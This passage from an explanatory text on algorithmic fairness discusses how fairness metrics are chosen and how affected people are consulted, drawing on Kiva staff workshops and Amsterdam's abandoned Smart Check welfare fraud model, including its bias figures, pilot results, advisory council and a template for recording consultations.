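A parity metric could compare how often men's and women's loans attract enough money. The employees raised several concerns that this comparison would miss. One was borrowers' dignity, which depends on how photographs and stories portray them. An employee thought it unfair that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would probably attract more lenders. Another concern was who should decide which loans deserve prominence. Some worried about "playing God", and one suggested rotating loans like the stalls at a farmers' market, so that everyone gets a good place at some point. An employee also mentioned lenders who had lost money without understanding the risk. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues turned these concerns into possible indicators, including the features of photographs, the share of lenders who rely on recommendations, and people's own views of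 whether the process was fair.

Only Kiva staff took part, not borrowers or lenders. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and working with borrowers in dozens of countries would have raised language, practical and ethical problems. The employees knew the borrowers' difficulties well, but their position may have affected what they wanted to measure. One of their most popular fairness indicators was lender conversion, which tracks whether lenders become regular users. They argued that returning lenders fund more borrowers, which is plausible. But Kiva would want to track conversion anyway, and a borrower whose loan attracted no money might not consider it a measure of fairness.

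### Smart Check and its metric

Amsterdam consulted people who live on benefits about Smart Check, a welfare model that the city began designing in 2019 and scrapped after a pilot. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, traces the model's history. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. According to a city adviser, more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime.

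The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city deliberately excluded gender, nationality and age.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city defined bias using the "false positive share", the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so the burden should fall evenly across groups. It rejected comparing the proportion of flags that are wrong (1 − PPV) because it thought this measure concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The city named a harm, a rejected alternative and a reason for rejecting it, which is more than most developers offer.

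Lighthouse Reports also calculated how the first model scored on other metrics.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Judged by the share of wrong flags, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. By the other three measures, it was harder on everyone else. The city's metric also gives a smaller gap (1.3 to 1) than the false positive rate does (1.7 to 1), because

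false positive share = FPR × (1 − p),

where p is the share of the group whose applications deserved investigation. The figures imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the city had equalized its metric exactly, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch one. The difference between the two metrics would almost disappear in a population where few applications have serious problems. But it mattered in these data, and p itself came from labels that the city admitted were subjective.

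### What the participation council said

In autumn 2021, about two years after design work began, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients and advocates. After the council's feedback, the city cut the number of variables, removing some that might introduce bias, such as age. Two more meetings did not persuade the members. In March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

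The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it and said there was "too much emotion" in the group.

The council mainly objected to scoring people at all, so it had no reason to prefer one way of comparing the scores, and the published accounts don't suggest that the city asked it to. Others have since taken a similar position. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

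Elected politicians had no say in the metric either. The city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed", not asked to vote. Officials and data scientists had made the decision, so the project satisfied neither view of who should choose.

### The pilot and the end of the project

In its first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants, and it did the reverse for the rest. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap between them in how often flags were wrong grew substantially.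 The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people also grew substantially, and the city hadn't checked how the model treated parents.

The pilot took place in 2023, from April to July according to the city and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

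Some of that reversal could be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Setting a tolerance in advance would have helped the city interpret such a result, but the published accounts don't mention one. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, a standard no pilot of this size could meet.

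The team wanted to keep testing for about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### What the city's reasoning achieved

Because the city had committed to a definition of bias, its own analysts could detect the first model's failure before it affected any applicant. They also tested the caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Outsiders could check the reasoning because the city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and ran the journalists' tests on data that it couldn't legally share. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to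 test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

The reasoning did not protect groups that nobody had thought to test, and it did not stop bias from returning in the pilot. One member of the Participation Council, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. If the city had asked the council which groups to compare, somebody might well have mentioned mothers. Ending the project also returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept.

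The city's public account is also much less detailed than its internal one. The official entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, includes no fairness metric or pilot results and doesn't mention the Participation Council. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the project ended. It still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

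### Disagreement among participants

Critics of participation point out that the people consulted will disagree. Luo's participants paired gender alone with seven different metrics. A team could adopt the most popular pairing, but Luo and colleagues warn that this might carry over society's prejudices. Negotiation can end in deadlock and is hard to organise for large numbers of people. If the team requires a model to pass every metric that anyone asks for, there may be no useful model that does.

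But experts also disagree, as the conflicting decision trees show, so disagreement is a weak reason to leave claimants out. It is a good reason to record how opinions split and how the team combined the answers.

The office could also ask claimants what a check does to them, and whether innocent people in every group should run the same risk of being flagged or a flag should be equally likely to be correct for every group. Claimants could answer without mastering the formulas, and the data team could then work out which metric follows. These questions are easier than ones about the metrics, which nine of Luo's 26 participants said took considerable time and effort to understand. Even so, a quick survey might not be enough, because ten of the participants changed their ranking of features during the session.

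### Token consultation

An organisation may also consult people without intending to change anything important. In Amsterdam's consultation, the council did get age removed, but the process began late and the city did not act on the members' main request. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* later listed Smart Check as an example of involving citizens. In both that document and Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, the city credited the council with "valuable input" but did not mention that the council had asked it to stop.

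The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official explanation, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), doesn't mention Smart Check and says only that an evaluation had found the system wasn't working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor. The city must give the new council adequate information in time and expressly weigh its advice, but doesn't have to follow it. Former members of the old council can't join, which gives other people a turn but excludes those who know most about what happened with Smart Check.

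A veto would prevent token consultation, but it would also give a small, appointed group power over a policy that affects everyone. Requiring elected officials to reply in writing to each objection is a reasonable compromise. They would still make the decision, but they couldn't ignore a request to stop.

### The cost in time

Luo's 30 sessions took about 55 hours, with a researcher present throughout, and each participant received a £15 voucher. That would be a small expense for a project like Amsterdam's, which cost the city more than half a million euros, but it could be prohibitive for a team with three weeks to deliver a model and would be excessive for a film recommender. Rules can also limit delay. Amsterdam's new council has six weeks to give advice when asked, with one extension of up to four weeks, and the city may ignore late advice.

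Participation is a burden on participants too. The people with the most to lose from a fraud check may be the least able to attend meetings, and Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that participation can favour the most vocal or available people. An office that keeps consulting the same few advocates will save effort but may hear little from claimants outside the advocates' organisations.

### What to record about a consultation

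The record of a metric choice needs an entry on consultation as well as one on who decided. The table lists what the consultation entry should cover and shows a completed one for Smart Check.

| What to record | Smart Check |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and for whom they spoke | A council of 15, including benefit recipients and advocates, for the city's welfare claimants |
| When, and what was still undecided | Autumn 2021 to March 2022, after about two years of design. The variables could still change |
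| What they said | Stop the experiment, because it affects fundamental rights and few applications are fraudulent |
| What changed as a result | Fewer variables, with age among those removed |
| What did not change, and why | The city went ahead with the pilot. Its register entry gives no reply to the council |

An organisation that consulted only its staff, as in the Kiva workshops, should state this in the first row and name the groups it couldn't reach. If the consultation changed nothing, the organisation should record that too, because participants may have agreed with the plan. A dated draft from before the consultation would let readers check any claim that something changed.

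The entry should also explain how a claimant can still object, who must reply and by what date. An office that only wants to inform people could leave this out, but should then tell them the decision is final.
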